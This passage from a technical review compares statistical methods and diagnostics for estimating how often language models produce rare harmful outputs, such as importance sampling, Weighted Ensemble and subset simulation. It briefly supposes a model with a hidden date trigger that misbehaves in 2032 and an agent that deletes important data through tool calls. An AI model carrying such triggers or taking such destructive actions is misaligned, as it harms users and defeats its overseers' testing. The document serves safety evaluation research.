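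For events that require several words, the method replaces only the draw that completes the event, so the earlier words still have to appear by chance. With 512,000 texts, the standard errors for the rarest three-word events were 7% and 9%, even though these events were hundreds of times more common than the rarest single word.

### When the worst estimates get the best score

The usual measure of error in this field is the relative mean squared error, the average of (μ̂/μ − 1)² over repeated estimates, where μ̂ is the estimate and μ is the true value. An estimate ten times the true value contributes 81 and one a hundred times the true value contributes 9,801, but an underestimate contributes at most 1, even when the estimate is zero.

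This means a useless estimator can easily score well on the measure. For an event with probability μ = 10⁻¹⁰, naive sampling with n = 1,000 texts has a relative mean squared error of about 1/(nμ), or 10 million. A program that always printed zero would have an error of 1, which is ten million times lower, and its advantage would grow as the event became rarer.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in their results. Among tokens spanning six orders of magnitude in probability, their estimates were worst for one with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰. The estimates were widely scattered and generally too low, yet this token showed the largest improvement over naive sampling in relative mean squared error. A proposal like this might occasionally produce an enormous overestimate that would greatly increase the measured error, but a few hundred repetitions could easily fail to include one.

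They used quantile log error instead. The log error of an estimate is the absolute value of log₁₀(μ̂/μ), so an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both score 1, and an estimate of zero has infinite error. The quantile log error is the 95th percentile of these values over repeated runs, so a value of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the true value.

Naive sampling meets this standard with about 3/μ samples. By the "rule of 3", that many samples give a 95% chance of at least one hit, and a single hit gives an estimate a third of the true value. The standard is lenient toward importance sampling too, since a proposal that missed 85% of the event's probability in every run would score about 0.8 and pass. The remaining 5% of runs can also be wrong by any amount, so this measure, unlike the mean squared error, doesn't reflect how bad the worst estimates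 are.

### How many samples the trained proposals saved

GPT-2 Small's figure of about 1,100 samples at 50 tokens, against some 90 million for naive sampling, is an average over ten words and leaves out training. With training included, the method that Yang and colleagues propose took an average of about 37 minutes on one processor, against 24.5 days, a saving of 949 times. (The averages are geometric means.)

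Some cases are much worse than the averages. Training takes 1,067 seconds and each weighted sample takes about 0.025 seconds, so a run with 1,100 samples would take about 18 minutes, half the reported average. For the average to be that high, at least one of the ten words must have needed more than 45,000 samples.

The trained proposal needed fewer samples than naive sampling in 230 of the 235 single-word tests compared, and at least 1,000 times fewer in 58%. An evaluator without reference probabilities could not have identified the five exceptions. With only 128 samples after training, the quantile log error for GPT-2's rarest words averaged 1.17, so 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the reference probability.

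The reduction in samples was smaller on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, than on GPT-2 Small, which has 120 million. At 10 tokens, for words of similar rarity, Gemma-2 needed 1,445 samples instead of the 1.35 × 10⁸ needed for naive sampling. That is about 93,000 times fewer, compared with 250,000 times fewer for GPT-2. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because Gemma-2's vocabulary is five times as large. The tests also used different prompts and target words for each model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of model size.

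The researchers also tested events that required three words within ten tokens, either in a given order or in any order. The table shows how many times fewer samples their method needed than naive sampling, not counting training.

| Words | Probability in any order | Share in the listed order | Saving, listed order | Saving, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 39% | 12 | 1.8 |
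| the, was, people | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% | 113 | 15 |
| a, the, king | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 15% | 388 | 39 |
| the, was, village | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7% | 1,020 | 58 |
| the, was, connect | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 34% | 2,090 | 196 |

Three words can appear in six orders, and a proposal for the any-order event has to cover all the important ones. A proposal that produced "the", "was" and "village" only in the listed order would miss 93% of the event. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction in samples for any-order events to this difficulty, but part of the difference arises because these events are more common, so naive sampling needs fewer samples. For the "village" events, the trained proposal needed 512 samples with the order fixed and 640 with any order allowed, while naive sampling needed 521,040 and 37,162 respectively. The trained proposal's increase was larger for "connect", from 1,152 samples with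 the order fixed to 4,096 with any order allowed.

Training took more compute than it saved for the most common events. Counting training, the largest savings fell from 2,090 times to 35 times for ordered words, and from 196 times to 11 times for words in any order.

### What the tests leave out

These results show that a trained copy can cover an event that arises in many different ways, since a word can follow many different beginnings. But the search signal was unusually good. For single words, it was the log-probability of the word that defined the event, so it favored every text in the event. For a harmful answer, an evaluator would have to guess at a signal, and that signal's recall would be unknown.

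The test closest to a judged behavior used a profanity classifier, which adds up a score for each word and flags a text if the total is high enough. At the strictest threshold and 10 tokens, the trained proposal needed 64 samples on GPT-2, compared with 34,858 for naive sampling. This event has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁵, and the reference estimate, from ordinary counting, has a standard error of 15%. The classifier's score is easy to turn into a training signal because each word contributes separately, whereas a judge that evaluates an answer as a whole provides no per-word scores.

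Yang and colleagues used texts of at most 50 tokens and models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. They explain that measuring the spread of repeated estimates for hundreds of events took too much computing to use longer texts or larger models. Angell and colleagues studied larger models and realistic answers but lacked reliable reference values for the rarest failures. Neither study tests a harmful behavior with a known probability below 10⁻⁴.

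For models that reason before answering, Angell and colleagues point out that their formula still applies if the judge reads only the final answer, but the weight must include every token of the reasoning, which can run to thousands. They did not test reasoning models or conversations with several turns.

The definition of the event may also change after training, for example when a developer adopts a stricter judge. The evaluator can apply the new judge to the stored samples, but the proposal was trained to produce the old event more often, and the new event may include texts that the proposal rarely produces. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to sample only from the base model and use more of the sampling budget on promising partial answers. Those samples can be reused for a new event without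 bias, although the precision still depends on which partial answers were continued.

### The need for token probabilities

Calculating each importance weight requires the base model's probability for a text sampled from the proposal. An ordinary chat service is therefore not enough, because the evaluator must be able to submit a finished text and get back the probability of each token. The evaluator also needs a way to build the proposal. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights for this, but they suggest that later methods might only require supplying the beginning of an answer and reading the next-token probabilities.

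A service that reports only the few most probable tokens at each step may not give enough information to compute the weights. The altered copy will sometimes sample a token that is not on the base model's list, and that text's weight is then unknown. Counting it as zero would push the estimate down.

Small errors in the reported probabilities would also compound over a long text. A developer can compute the probabilities directly from its own model, but an outside evaluator has to get them from the developer. If the model's reasoning is hidden, the evaluator would also need the probabilities of the hidden tokens.

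## Does adaptive search repair a poor proposal?

Even when a proposal never produces the event, some of its texts may come closer than others, and an evaluator can concentrate the next round of sampling on those. Adaptive methods repeat this step many times and track how it changes the probabilities. In classical applications, the problem provides a measure of closeness. If the event is a queue growing past 1,000 customers, a queue of 800 is closer than a queue of 200. Evaluators of language models have to find such a measure for text, and every method in this section depends on how good that measure is.

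### Refitting the proposal to the best samples

The cross-entropy method, which the Carnegie Mellon team used on math questions, learns from failures that have already occurred. When there are none, the classical version sets itself an easier target. It ranks the texts in each batch by a score, keeps the top fraction (the elite), and changes the proposal to increase

Σ w̄ᵢ log q(yᵢ),

where the sum covers only the elite texts and w̄ᵢ is a text's importance weight, rescaled so that the elite's weights add up to 1. If this works, the next batch scores higher, the bar for joining the elite rises, and after enough rounds the event itself becomes common.

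Yang and colleagues tested adaptive search on GPT-2 Small with ten-token texts, ranked by the search signal from their own method, Iterative Unalignment. They ran 300 rounds of 128 texts, kept the top 15% (about 19 texts) each round, and then drew 64,000 new texts from the final proposal. The word "mere" appeared 64 times, 1.6 times as often as under the base model. Two rarer word fragments, "atten" and "iminary", appeared once each, or 1.4 and 8.8 times their base-model rates. These single hits are little evidence that the search helped, because the base model would produce "atten" at least once in 64,000 texts about half the time and "iminary" about 11% of the time.

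The formula suggests why the proposal barely changed. A text can rank highly because the target word was relatively likely at some step, even though the model drew a different word. But log q(yᵢ) includes only the words the model drew, so refitting raises their probabilities and does not directly raise the target word's. Iterative Unalignment instead uses the same signal to adjust the target word's probability, whether or not the word has ever appeared.

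Yang and colleagues also tried the method without the importance weights. The retrained model concentrated so strongly on the elite texts that its estimates were far too low. The weights connect the refitting to the base model. Without them, a text that the proposal already produces too often counts fully each time it enters the elite, so it becomes even more common in the next round.

Of the versions tested, the best searched over steering vectors, which shift the model's activations or next-token scores without changing its weights. Each round drew 128 random vectors, generated one text with each, and moved the center of the search halfway toward the average of the best 30%. At 10 tokens, this saved many samples at some levels of accuracy. At 50 tokens, it saved no measurable number of samples for single words and needed more samples than naive sampling for the profanity event. Each vector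 was judged on only one text, so a poor vector could score well by chance.

### Copying promising beginnings

Sequential Monte Carlo works on texts while the model is still writing them. It extends many partial texts side by side, and every so often it copies the promising ones and drops others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), by Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, uses a learned score called a twist function. The twist ψ_t of a partial text should be proportional to the chance that a text with this beginning will end in the event. If the base model writes the tokens, step t multiplies a partial text's weight by

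ψ_t(y₁…y_t) / ψ_{t−1}(y₁…y_{t−1}).

If the next word raises a text's chance of failure from one in a million to one in a thousand, the text gains a factor of 1,000 and gets far more copies than the others. For finished texts, the judge's verdict Φ replaces the twist. The estimate of μ is the product of the average factors from all steps.

Zhao and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods for language models, which scored a partial text by what it already contained or by the next few tokens. Often only the finished text shows whether the event has occurred, so a useful twist has to predict how the text will end. Yang and colleagues left the learned version out of their comparisons because training a twist directly on a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event.

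They did test a substitute. For each partial text, they generated 20 two-token continuations, averaged the target word's log-probability along them, and resampled the partial texts according to the result. For ten words with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, the average efficiency was 0.87 times that of naive sampling. This tested the short look-ahead that Zhao and colleagues were trying to improve on, so it provides little evidence about learned twists. Resampling also can't help much when the target word stays very unlikely after every beginning and the base model still has to draw it.

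Yang and colleagues found that repeated resampling had left only a few distinct beginnings. Some loss is unavoidable even if every partial text has the same score. When we redraw 1,000 texts at random with replacement, we leave out about 37% of them. If we do this after each of the first 49 tokens of a 50-token text, the final 1,000 texts descend from fewer than 40 of the original first tokens. Unequal scores speed up the loss. The surviving texts may include many hits, but they share a few beginnings, and the search has lost routes that began differently.

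Liu and colleagues, who developed the Weighted Ensemble method discussed below, tested twisted sequential Monte Carlo on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using five runs of 1,024 samples each. Its average estimate was 0.012 for a disinformation event with a reference probability of 0.026, and 0.008 for a harassment event with a reference probability of 0.038. For an event about illegal goods, with a reference probability of 0.0025, all five runs returned zero. The adaptive method did worse on this event than naive sampling would have, since the same number of naive samples would produce about 13 hits on average and has only about a three in a million chance of producing none.

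### Walking from one text to the next

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted a technique from molecular simulation to study how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. They measured difficulty with the automated readability index, a standard formula. They also studied how often the model writes text that is unusually probable or improbable.

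For a measured quantity φ(y), such as reading difficulty, they define a family of tilted distributions,

p_λ(y) = p(y) e^(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ),

where λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wu and Hilton's random walk uses the same kind of tilt on prompts, but it replaces one token at a time. Dorman and colleagues instead cut the current text at a random point and let a model write a new ending, so the text stays fluent. If the base model writes the ending and the length stays the same, the rule is to accept the new text with probability

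min(1, e^(−λ[φ(new) − φ(old)])),

and otherwise to keep the old one. After enough steps, the walk visits each text as often as p_λ requires.

The evaluator runs walks at several strengths λⱼ and pools the results as a mixture with shares αⱼ. The base probability p(y) appears in every component, so it cancels from the importance weight:

w(y) = 1 / Σⱼ [αⱼ e^(−λⱼφ(y)) / Z(λⱼ)].

This weight is not a product over tokens, so two texts with the same φ have the same weight whether they contain 20 tokens or 2,000. The difficulty is instead in finding the constants Z(λⱼ), which are not known in advance. Dorman and colleagues obtain them from the pooled samples by solving a set of simultaneous equations, a procedure called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. It works well only if samples from neighboring strengths overlap, because the overlap links one constant to the next. The walks can also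 miss whole groups of texts, as Wu and Hilton's can.

Yang and colleagues point out that Dorman and colleagues checked their results against naive sampling, which leaves the rarest part of their distributions unverified. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the method on words with known probabilities. The score was again the average log-probability of the target word. For each word, they used ten strengths, with ten walks at each, and 128,000 texts in total. By their count, this took 1.38 times as much computing as training their own proposal and drawing 128 samples from it.

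| Word or fragment | Reference probability | Share of walk texts with the word | Estimate from walks | Estimate from retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

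The walks never produced any of the three rarest words, but they could still pass the usual convergence check, the Gelman–Rubin statistic. It compares variation between walks with variation within each one. If every walk stays among texts without the word, the walks are similar to each other and pass.

Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to the local moves, which rarely reach an isolated group of texts. The table suggests another explanation, that the tilt was too weak. The walks made even "mere" only 1.7 times as frequent. At the strongest setting, a beginning that makes the word 20 times more likely at every step becomes only 20 times more common, and the new ending still has to include the word. Walks with a stronger tilt might have found more, but Yang and colleagues used the same ten strengths for every word.

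They also ran the cross-entropy and look-ahead tests, so most of the failures in this section so far come from one group testing alternatives to its own method. The events suited that method, because gradient training can directly raise the probability of a chosen word. The evidence is also limited, with one training run per word for weighted cross-entropy and one estimate per word for the walks. A group that preferred Markov chains would probably have tuned the tilt. The tests still show that a signal good enough for one method can be nearly useless for another.

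### Climbing through intermediate levels

Another approach breaks one very small probability into several moderate ones. Let s(y) be a score, and let the event be that s reaches τ. For rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ,

Pr(s ≥ τ) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Engineers use a method called subset simulation, which can break a probability of one in a million into six factors of one in ten. Statisticians call a closely related method adaptive multilevel splitting. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method starts with N samples and uses their scores to set the next level. It discards the samples below that level and copies the survivors until there are N again. Because the copies are identical, a Markov chain then changes each one a little, rejecting any change that would take it below the level. The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions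 from each round.

With 1,000 samples at each of six levels, the relative error would be about √(6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 23%, if the samples were independent. Naive sampling would need about 18.5 million texts for the same accuracy, compared with 6,000 here. In practice, many of the samples descend from the same survivors, so they are not independent and the real error is larger.

The method needs a way to change a sample slightly without losing its score, which is awkward for text, where replacing one word can change everything. Parulekar and Liu avoid the problem by splitting on a model's activations, where a gradient shows which small moves raise the score. Eshra and colleagues avoid it by placing prompts on a continuous map. Their system, RareTrap, draws a vector z of D independent, normally distributed numbers. For each position ℓ in the prompt, it calculates a point

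e_ℓ(z) = m + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z

and fills the position with the token whose embedding is nearest. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a language model represents a token. Here the embeddings come from a separate "surrogate" model, m and C are their mean and covariance, Q is a random projection, and R_ℓ is a random rotation for that position. A small change in z changes a few tokens or none, so subset simulation can climb through the values of z.

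The model under test receives the finished prompt and returns its most probable answer, which RareTrap scores for either length or repetition. Because the system needs only the model's answers, Eshra and colleagues could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (for length only) along with ten open models, using as few as 200 evaluations. Length suits the method well because there are many possible lengths between 400 and 40,000 tokens.

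The map cannot produce most prompts. Every position depends on the same D numbers, so the covariance of the whole prompt has rank at most D. Before rounding to the nearest token, the point for one position normally determines the points for all the others. Suppose D is 5 and a prompt has 20 positions, each with 50,000 possible tokens. Of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts, at most about 10⁵⁰ can occur, by a standard bound on the number of regions that flat boundaries can create. A failure that requires one phrase at the start and an unrelated phrase at the end may have probability exactly zero under the map, even if users send such prompts.

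The map also explains why changing the surrogate changed some estimates so much. Another surrogate has a different vocabulary and embeddings, so the same z gives a different prompt. Even with the same surrogate, redrawing the random matrices Q and R_ℓ would produce a new map with its own true failure probability. An estimate can still be correct for the map that produced it. Two models tested on one map receive the same prompts with the same probabilities, and Eshra and colleagues intend their estimates for comparing models in this way.

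Splitting can also lose a route to the event, much as training a proposal can. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million and two routes. A tenth of all texts begin in a way that leads to route A, and one in a million of those produce the event. Only one text in 100,000 begins in a way that leads to route B, but 9% of those produce the event, so B accounts for 90% of the event's probability. A starting set of 1,000 texts has a 99% chance of containing no B beginning. If the score then guides the search smoothly up route A, and later changes to the texts never reach B, the final estimate is 10⁻⁷, ten times too low, even though many texts survive at every level.

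### Reallocating samples without changing the model

Weighted Ensemble, the method of Liu and colleagues, doesn't use a proposal. The base model writes every token, so there are no p/q ratios to compute, and the evaluator doesn't need token probabilities. The evaluator only needs to be able to stop a partial answer and continue it several times from that point.

The method starts N answers, each with a weight of 1/N. At fixed checkpoints, it sorts the partial answers into groups and sets the number of copies for each group. It draws the copies within a group at random, in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among them. If 990 of 1,000 partial answers look ordinary, 10 look promising, and each group gets 500 copies, then an ordinary copy weighs 0.99/500, or about 0.002, and a promising one weighs 0.01/500, or 0.00002. A promising copy that ends in the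 event adds 0.00002 to the estimate, compared with 0.001 under naive sampling.

This is unbiased for any grouping, including a useless one. Suppose a partial answer has weight w, and its group has total weight W and receives n copies. The partial answer gets nw/W of those copies on average, and each copy weighs W/n, so the average total weight of its copies is w, its original weight.

The grouping matters for the variance. Liu and colleagues prove that for large N the variance is about σ²/N, where

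σ² = Σ (π_b²/α_b) (U_b + V_b),

and the sum covers every group b at every checkpoint, with the start counting as a single group. Here π_b is the probability that the base model's text falls in the group, and α_b is the share of copies that the group receives. V_b is the variance, within the group, of the probability of ending in the event. U_b is the average variance that the next stretch of text will add to that probability. Naive sampling corresponds to σ² = μ(1 − μ), so the method saves samples only if σ² is smaller than that.

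A good grouping can greatly reduce the number of texts needed. Suppose that one beginning in a thousand is dangerous, that dangerous beginnings lead to the event one time in a thousand, and that other beginnings never do, so the event's probability μ is one in a million. If a single checkpoint separates the dangerous beginnings perfectly and gives them half the copies, σ² is 10⁻⁹ + (0.001²/0.5) × 0.001, or 3 × 10⁻⁹. Naive sampling needs about 330 times as many texts for the same precision.

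Random groups always make the estimate worse. With groups of equal probability and equal shares, the U terms add up to exactly μ(1 − μ), the variance of naive sampling, and the V terms add to that. The method then discards partial answers at random without reducing the variance.

Liu and colleagues tested several groupings on TinyStories-33M, using 14,336 samples per run. The target event was a story becoming toxic, as judged by a classifier. The gain in the table is the variance of naive sampling divided by that of the method. They report the gain for their own method, and the gains for the two proposal methods follow from the standard deviations they published.

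| Method | Runs with an estimate of zero | Final texts in the event | Standard deviation of estimates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling (calculated) | 84% | 0.001% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 12.5% | 44.7% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 10.9% | 45.0% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 91.2% | 0.1% | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
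| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 5.9% | 97.3% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, hidden states then score | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |

The toxicity score produced the most hits but had a larger variance than naive sampling. Liu and colleagues explain that the score measures how toxic the text already is, which, after only a few words, does little to predict how the story will develop. Their best version therefore grouped early partial texts by the model's internal activations and switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint. Its gain was 2.2, the highest of the three such versions in their main comparison; the lowest was 1.0. They had tried various layers and switching points, and an evaluator without a reference probability would not know which to pick.

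The average estimates are less informative than the spread. The reference probability, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, comes from about a million naive samples and therefore rests on 13 toxic stories. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, which includes the average of every method in the table except random grouping. Liu and colleagues report that one version was within 1% of the reference and that twisted sequential Monte Carlo was 10% off, but the reference is too uncertain to support such a ranking. (The published shares of zero estimates for Weighted Ensemble also fit 34 runs rather than the stated 40.)

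On the harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the combined grouping came closer to the reference than the other methods in all three reported categories. But two of the events had probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, which naive sampling can easily estimate. With the same 1,024 samples, naive estimates would have had standard deviations of about 0.0050 and 0.0060, compared with 0.0052 and 0.0076 for Weighted Ensemble. Weighted Ensemble's standard deviation was clearly smaller only for the third event, which had a probability of 0.25%, and that comparison is based on five runs.

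Keeping the base model helped most clearly when Liu and colleagues changed the definition of the event. They lowered the toxicity threshold for a story from 5 to 3, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the stored samples. The estimates from Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo and the method of Angell and colleagues were within 8% of the reference for the original event but about 60% too low for the wider one, because proposals aimed at very toxic stories seldom produced mildly toxic ones. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that used internal activations stayed within about 2%.

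### When nothing shows that the event is near

All these methods need a score that rises before the event happens. For some events there may be no such score. Suppose that a model's last few tokens decide whether it fails, and that nothing earlier affects the odds. Every partial answer then has the same probability μ of ending in the event, so V_b is zero in every group and U_b is zero until the final stretch. With one checkpoint, the variance formula for Weighted Ensemble reduces to

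σ² = μ(1 − μ) × Σ π_b²/α_b.

The sum is never less than 1. If the method gives half its copies to a group that makes up 1% of texts, the sum is 1.96, so the evaluator needs almost twice as many samples as with naive sampling.

The other methods have similar problems. If the score is unrelated to the event, the texts above each level of a splitting method are no more likely to fail than those below it, and the elite of a cross-entropy search is an arbitrary selection. If the score is the judge's verdict, all the harmless texts tie at zero and there is no intermediate level to set. A Markov chain with a constant score samples from the base distribution.

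Many harmful behaviors have a clear definition but no obvious scale. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. Anyone can check afterward whether the data is gone, but there is no natural measure of how close a harmless run came to deleting it. Hidden triggers are even harder to search for. Hilton imagines a model that misbehaves in 2032. Adding one clue about the date may leave its answers unchanged, so a search that uses only the answers can't detect that it is closer to the trigger.

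The model's activations may change before its answers do. In the TinyStories experiment, activations helped guide the search at a stage when the toxicity score was uninformative, but the gain over naive sampling was only about twofold. An evaluator could also train a separate model to predict the event from a partial text. This requires examples of failures, as training a twist does. An altered model can generate them with little compute, but a predictor trained on them may recognize only the ways that the altered model arrives at failures.

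## Which diagnostics give false comfort, and which give real warning?

Retraining a model, steering it and searching adaptively all produce a batch of weighted samples and an estimate. Most evaluators then judge the estimate by statistics computed from the same batch. These statistics often detect weight collapse, because the dominant weights are in the batch, but they seldom detect a missed mode, because the batch contains no texts from it. Some also lead evaluators to reject proposals that give accurate estimates.

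### One check in three forms

The most familiar check is the standard error, whose square is

SE² = (1/N) × [(1/N) Σ wᵢ² Φ(yᵢ) − μ̂²].

Two others look at the weights of the hits. The in-event effective sample size is

ESS_E = (Σ wᵢ Φ(yᵢ))² / Σ wᵢ² Φ(yᵢ),

and the largest share, Q, is the biggest in-event weight divided by the sum of all the in-event weights.

These are nearly the same check. Rearranging the first two formulas gives

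SE/μ̂ = √(1/ESS_E − 1/N),

so anyone who knows N can work out the relative standard error from ESS_E, or the reverse. The link with Q is looser, but ESS_E always lies between 1/Q and 1/Q². If the largest share is 1%, ESS_E is at least 100 and the relative standard error is at most 10%. An evaluator who reports a small standard error, a high in-event ESS and no dominant weight has therefore given one piece of evidence three times.

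A low effective sample size is a real warning that the estimate depends on a handful of texts, but it can greatly understate the error. In the two-word example with 500 tokens, if every text counts as the event, the true probability is 1. A batch of 10,000 texts usually has an effective sample size (ESS_E) of about 3 and typically gives an estimate around 0.001. Because ESS_E is never below 1, the relative standard error calculated from it is never above 100%. With an ESS_E of 3 it is 58%, so the 95% interval ends near 0.002, which is still about 500 times too low.

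A high effective sample size (ESS) shows only that the hits in the batch have similar weights. The hits in the two-mode example had similar weights, yet the estimate missed 90% of the risk. Yang and colleagues warn that modes missing from the batch can make the true chi-square divergence arbitrarily large while the measured ESS stays high.

A batch without the texts that have the largest importance weights gives both a lower estimate and a smaller standard error, so the confidence interval can be narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true value.

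### Why a small variance does not show convergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis object to using the sample variance to test convergence at all. The usual test is to keep sampling until SE² falls below some tolerance ε. They prove that for any ε there is a sample size at which SE² is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This sample size is the same for every proposal and target distribution, as long as the quantity being averaged has a mean square of at most 1. But the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large, so passing the test doesn't show that the estimate has converged.

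The theorem matters more in principle than in practice, since its limit on that sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1. The proof also doesn't cover versions of the test that normalize the variance, such as the relative standard error that an evaluator would use for a rare event. The two-mode example shows that the relative version can fail too.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's numerical example needs only ordinary sample sizes. Translated into text, the proposal writes 100 words, choosing each from two options with equal probability, while the base model chooses the first option 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is again the total probability, which is 1. They drew up to a million samples, and the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, regardless of the actual error.

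We calculate that about 65% of 1,000-sample batches contain no text with more than 66 first words. In those batches, the estimate averages 0.22, with a reported standard error of about 0.1. The true standard deviation of the estimate is about 53, nearly all of it from texts that most batches don't contain.

A small sample variance is therefore necessary for convergence but not sufficient. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect the same problem with estimates of the KL divergence, or with any diagnostic that is itself an importance sampling estimate. Samples too poor to estimate μ are probably also too poor to estimate the error in that estimate.

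### Averaging the largest share over many batches

Chatterjee and Diaconis instead propose q_n, the expected value of the largest share Q in a batch of n samples. The evaluator estimates it by drawing many batches of the same size and averaging Q across them. If the average is below a threshold such as 0.01, the batch size is large enough. Because Q always lies between 0 and 1, no single batch can change the average much.

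In the example with 100 words, q_n correctly indicated that the smaller batches had not converged, and it was much more stable than the estimated standard error. A second test was Donald Knuth's problem of estimating the number of paths that cross a 10 × 10 grid without touching themselves (about 1.6 × 10²⁴). There, q_n was above 0.2 at 1,000 sampled paths, started to become small at around 10,000, and was minuscule at 100,000.

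Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that if importance sampling has converged, q_n, the expected share of the total weight held by the largest single weight, must be small. A small q_n implies convergence only under extra conditions. In their counterexample, the proposal chooses uniformly among a very large number M of items, while the target gives slightly more than half its probability to one item and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until the number of samples approaches M, nearly every batch misses that item, so all the weights are equal and q_n is small.

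The two-mode failure has the same structure. For a rare event the target is q*, so the shares should be computed from the weights of the samples that fall in the event. With 1,000 samples, Q is about 0.002 in 99.9% of batches and rises to almost 1 only when a batch contains a text from the neglected mode. The exact value of q_n, which averages Q over all batches, is therefore about 0.003, and the estimate passes the test even though it is ten times too low.

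For larger batches, the exact value of q_n does give a warning, rising to about 0.01 at 10,000 samples and 0.09 at 100,000, because more of the batches include the neglected mode. But the evaluator has to estimate q_n, and almost all of its value at these sizes comes from the few batches that include that mode. Chatterjee and Diaconis used 500 batches for each point in their first example. With 10,000 samples per batch, that would take five million samples, enough to produce about five texts from the neglected mode. Pooling those samples into one estimate would have exposed the problem without q_n.

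### Two checks that a good proposal can fail

The full-batch ESS uses the weights of all samples, whether or not they are hits. Evaluators sometimes also check that the weights average to 1, as Sanz-Alonso notes they should in a large sample. Both checks test how well the weighted samples reproduce the whole base distribution, but a proposal for a rare event is meant to neglect most of that distribution.

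In one example, a base model produces an event with a probability of one in a million. Its other texts are harmless, and are either ordinary (99.9% of everything it writes) or odd (just under 0.1%). A proposal produces the event half the time, with the texts that contain it in exactly the right relative proportions. It writes odd harmless texts 49.9% of the time and ordinary ones only 0.1%. The importance weights are 999 for an ordinary text, 0.002 for an odd one and 0.000002 for one that contains the event.

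With 10,000 samples, this proposal estimates the event's probability with a relative error of 1%. But about ten of the samples are ordinary texts, and they carry 99.9% of the total weight, so the full-batch ESS is about 10. With 1,000 samples, the relative error would be about 3%, but 37% of batches would contain no ordinary texts, and the average weight in those batches would be 0.001 instead of 1. The evaluator would reject an accurate estimate because of texts that contribute nothing to it. The ideal proposal q* always fails the second check, because all its weights equal μ and their average is therefore μ instead of 1.

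A useless estimate can also pass these checks. Naive sampling gives every text a weight of exactly 1, so the average weight is 1 and the full-batch ESS is N, which are perfect scores. Yet if an event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, 10,000 naive samples will give an estimate of zero 99.999% of the time.

The average weight also cannot reveal a missed mode of a rare event. When the whole event has a probability of one in a million, missing all of it lowers the average by only a millionth, which is far less than the random variation among the harmless texts. The average would reveal the omission in Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, because a batch without the heavy item has an average weight of one half.

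### How the ESS formula lost the event

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, explain why the full-batch formula can be so misleading. The original definition, from a 1992 technical report by Kong, compares two variances for a particular quantity h:

ESS = N × (variance using N draws from the target) / (variance using N weighted draws from the proposal).

Under this definition, the same samples can be very useful for estimating one quantity and useless for another. But it is usually impossible to compute either variance. Kong's derivation reaches a usable formula by ignoring the bias from dividing by the sum of the weights, using Taylor approximations twice and dropping a remainder. The resulting formula, N/(1 + variance of the weights), no longer depends on the quantity h. Kong and two colleagues acknowledged in 1994 that the remainder isn't guaranteed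 to be small, but they considered the absence of h an advantage. Elvira and colleagues think thousands of publications have used the formula.

Elvira and colleagues show that the formula can err in both directions. If the target is a bell curve centered at zero and the proposal is the same curve shifted sideways, the formula overstates the ESS for estimating the mean, and the gap grows with the shift. If the proposal is centered correctly but too wide, the formula can understate the ESS. For a proposal with twice the standard deviation of the target, the formula gives 66% of N, while the true value for large samples is 116% of N. The weighted samples are better than draws from the target because the wide proposal produces more of the outlying values that contribute most to the variance. The formula cannot reflect this improvement because its maximum is N. They therefore reject the common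 belief that a low ESS always means failure.

The formula can similarly understate how well a mixture of proposals performs. In another example, the target is an equal mixture of three bell curves, and the samples come from the same mixture. Taking exactly a third of the samples from each curve, instead of choosing a curve at random each time, reduces the variance sevenfold. The formula gives the same value for both methods because every weight is 1.

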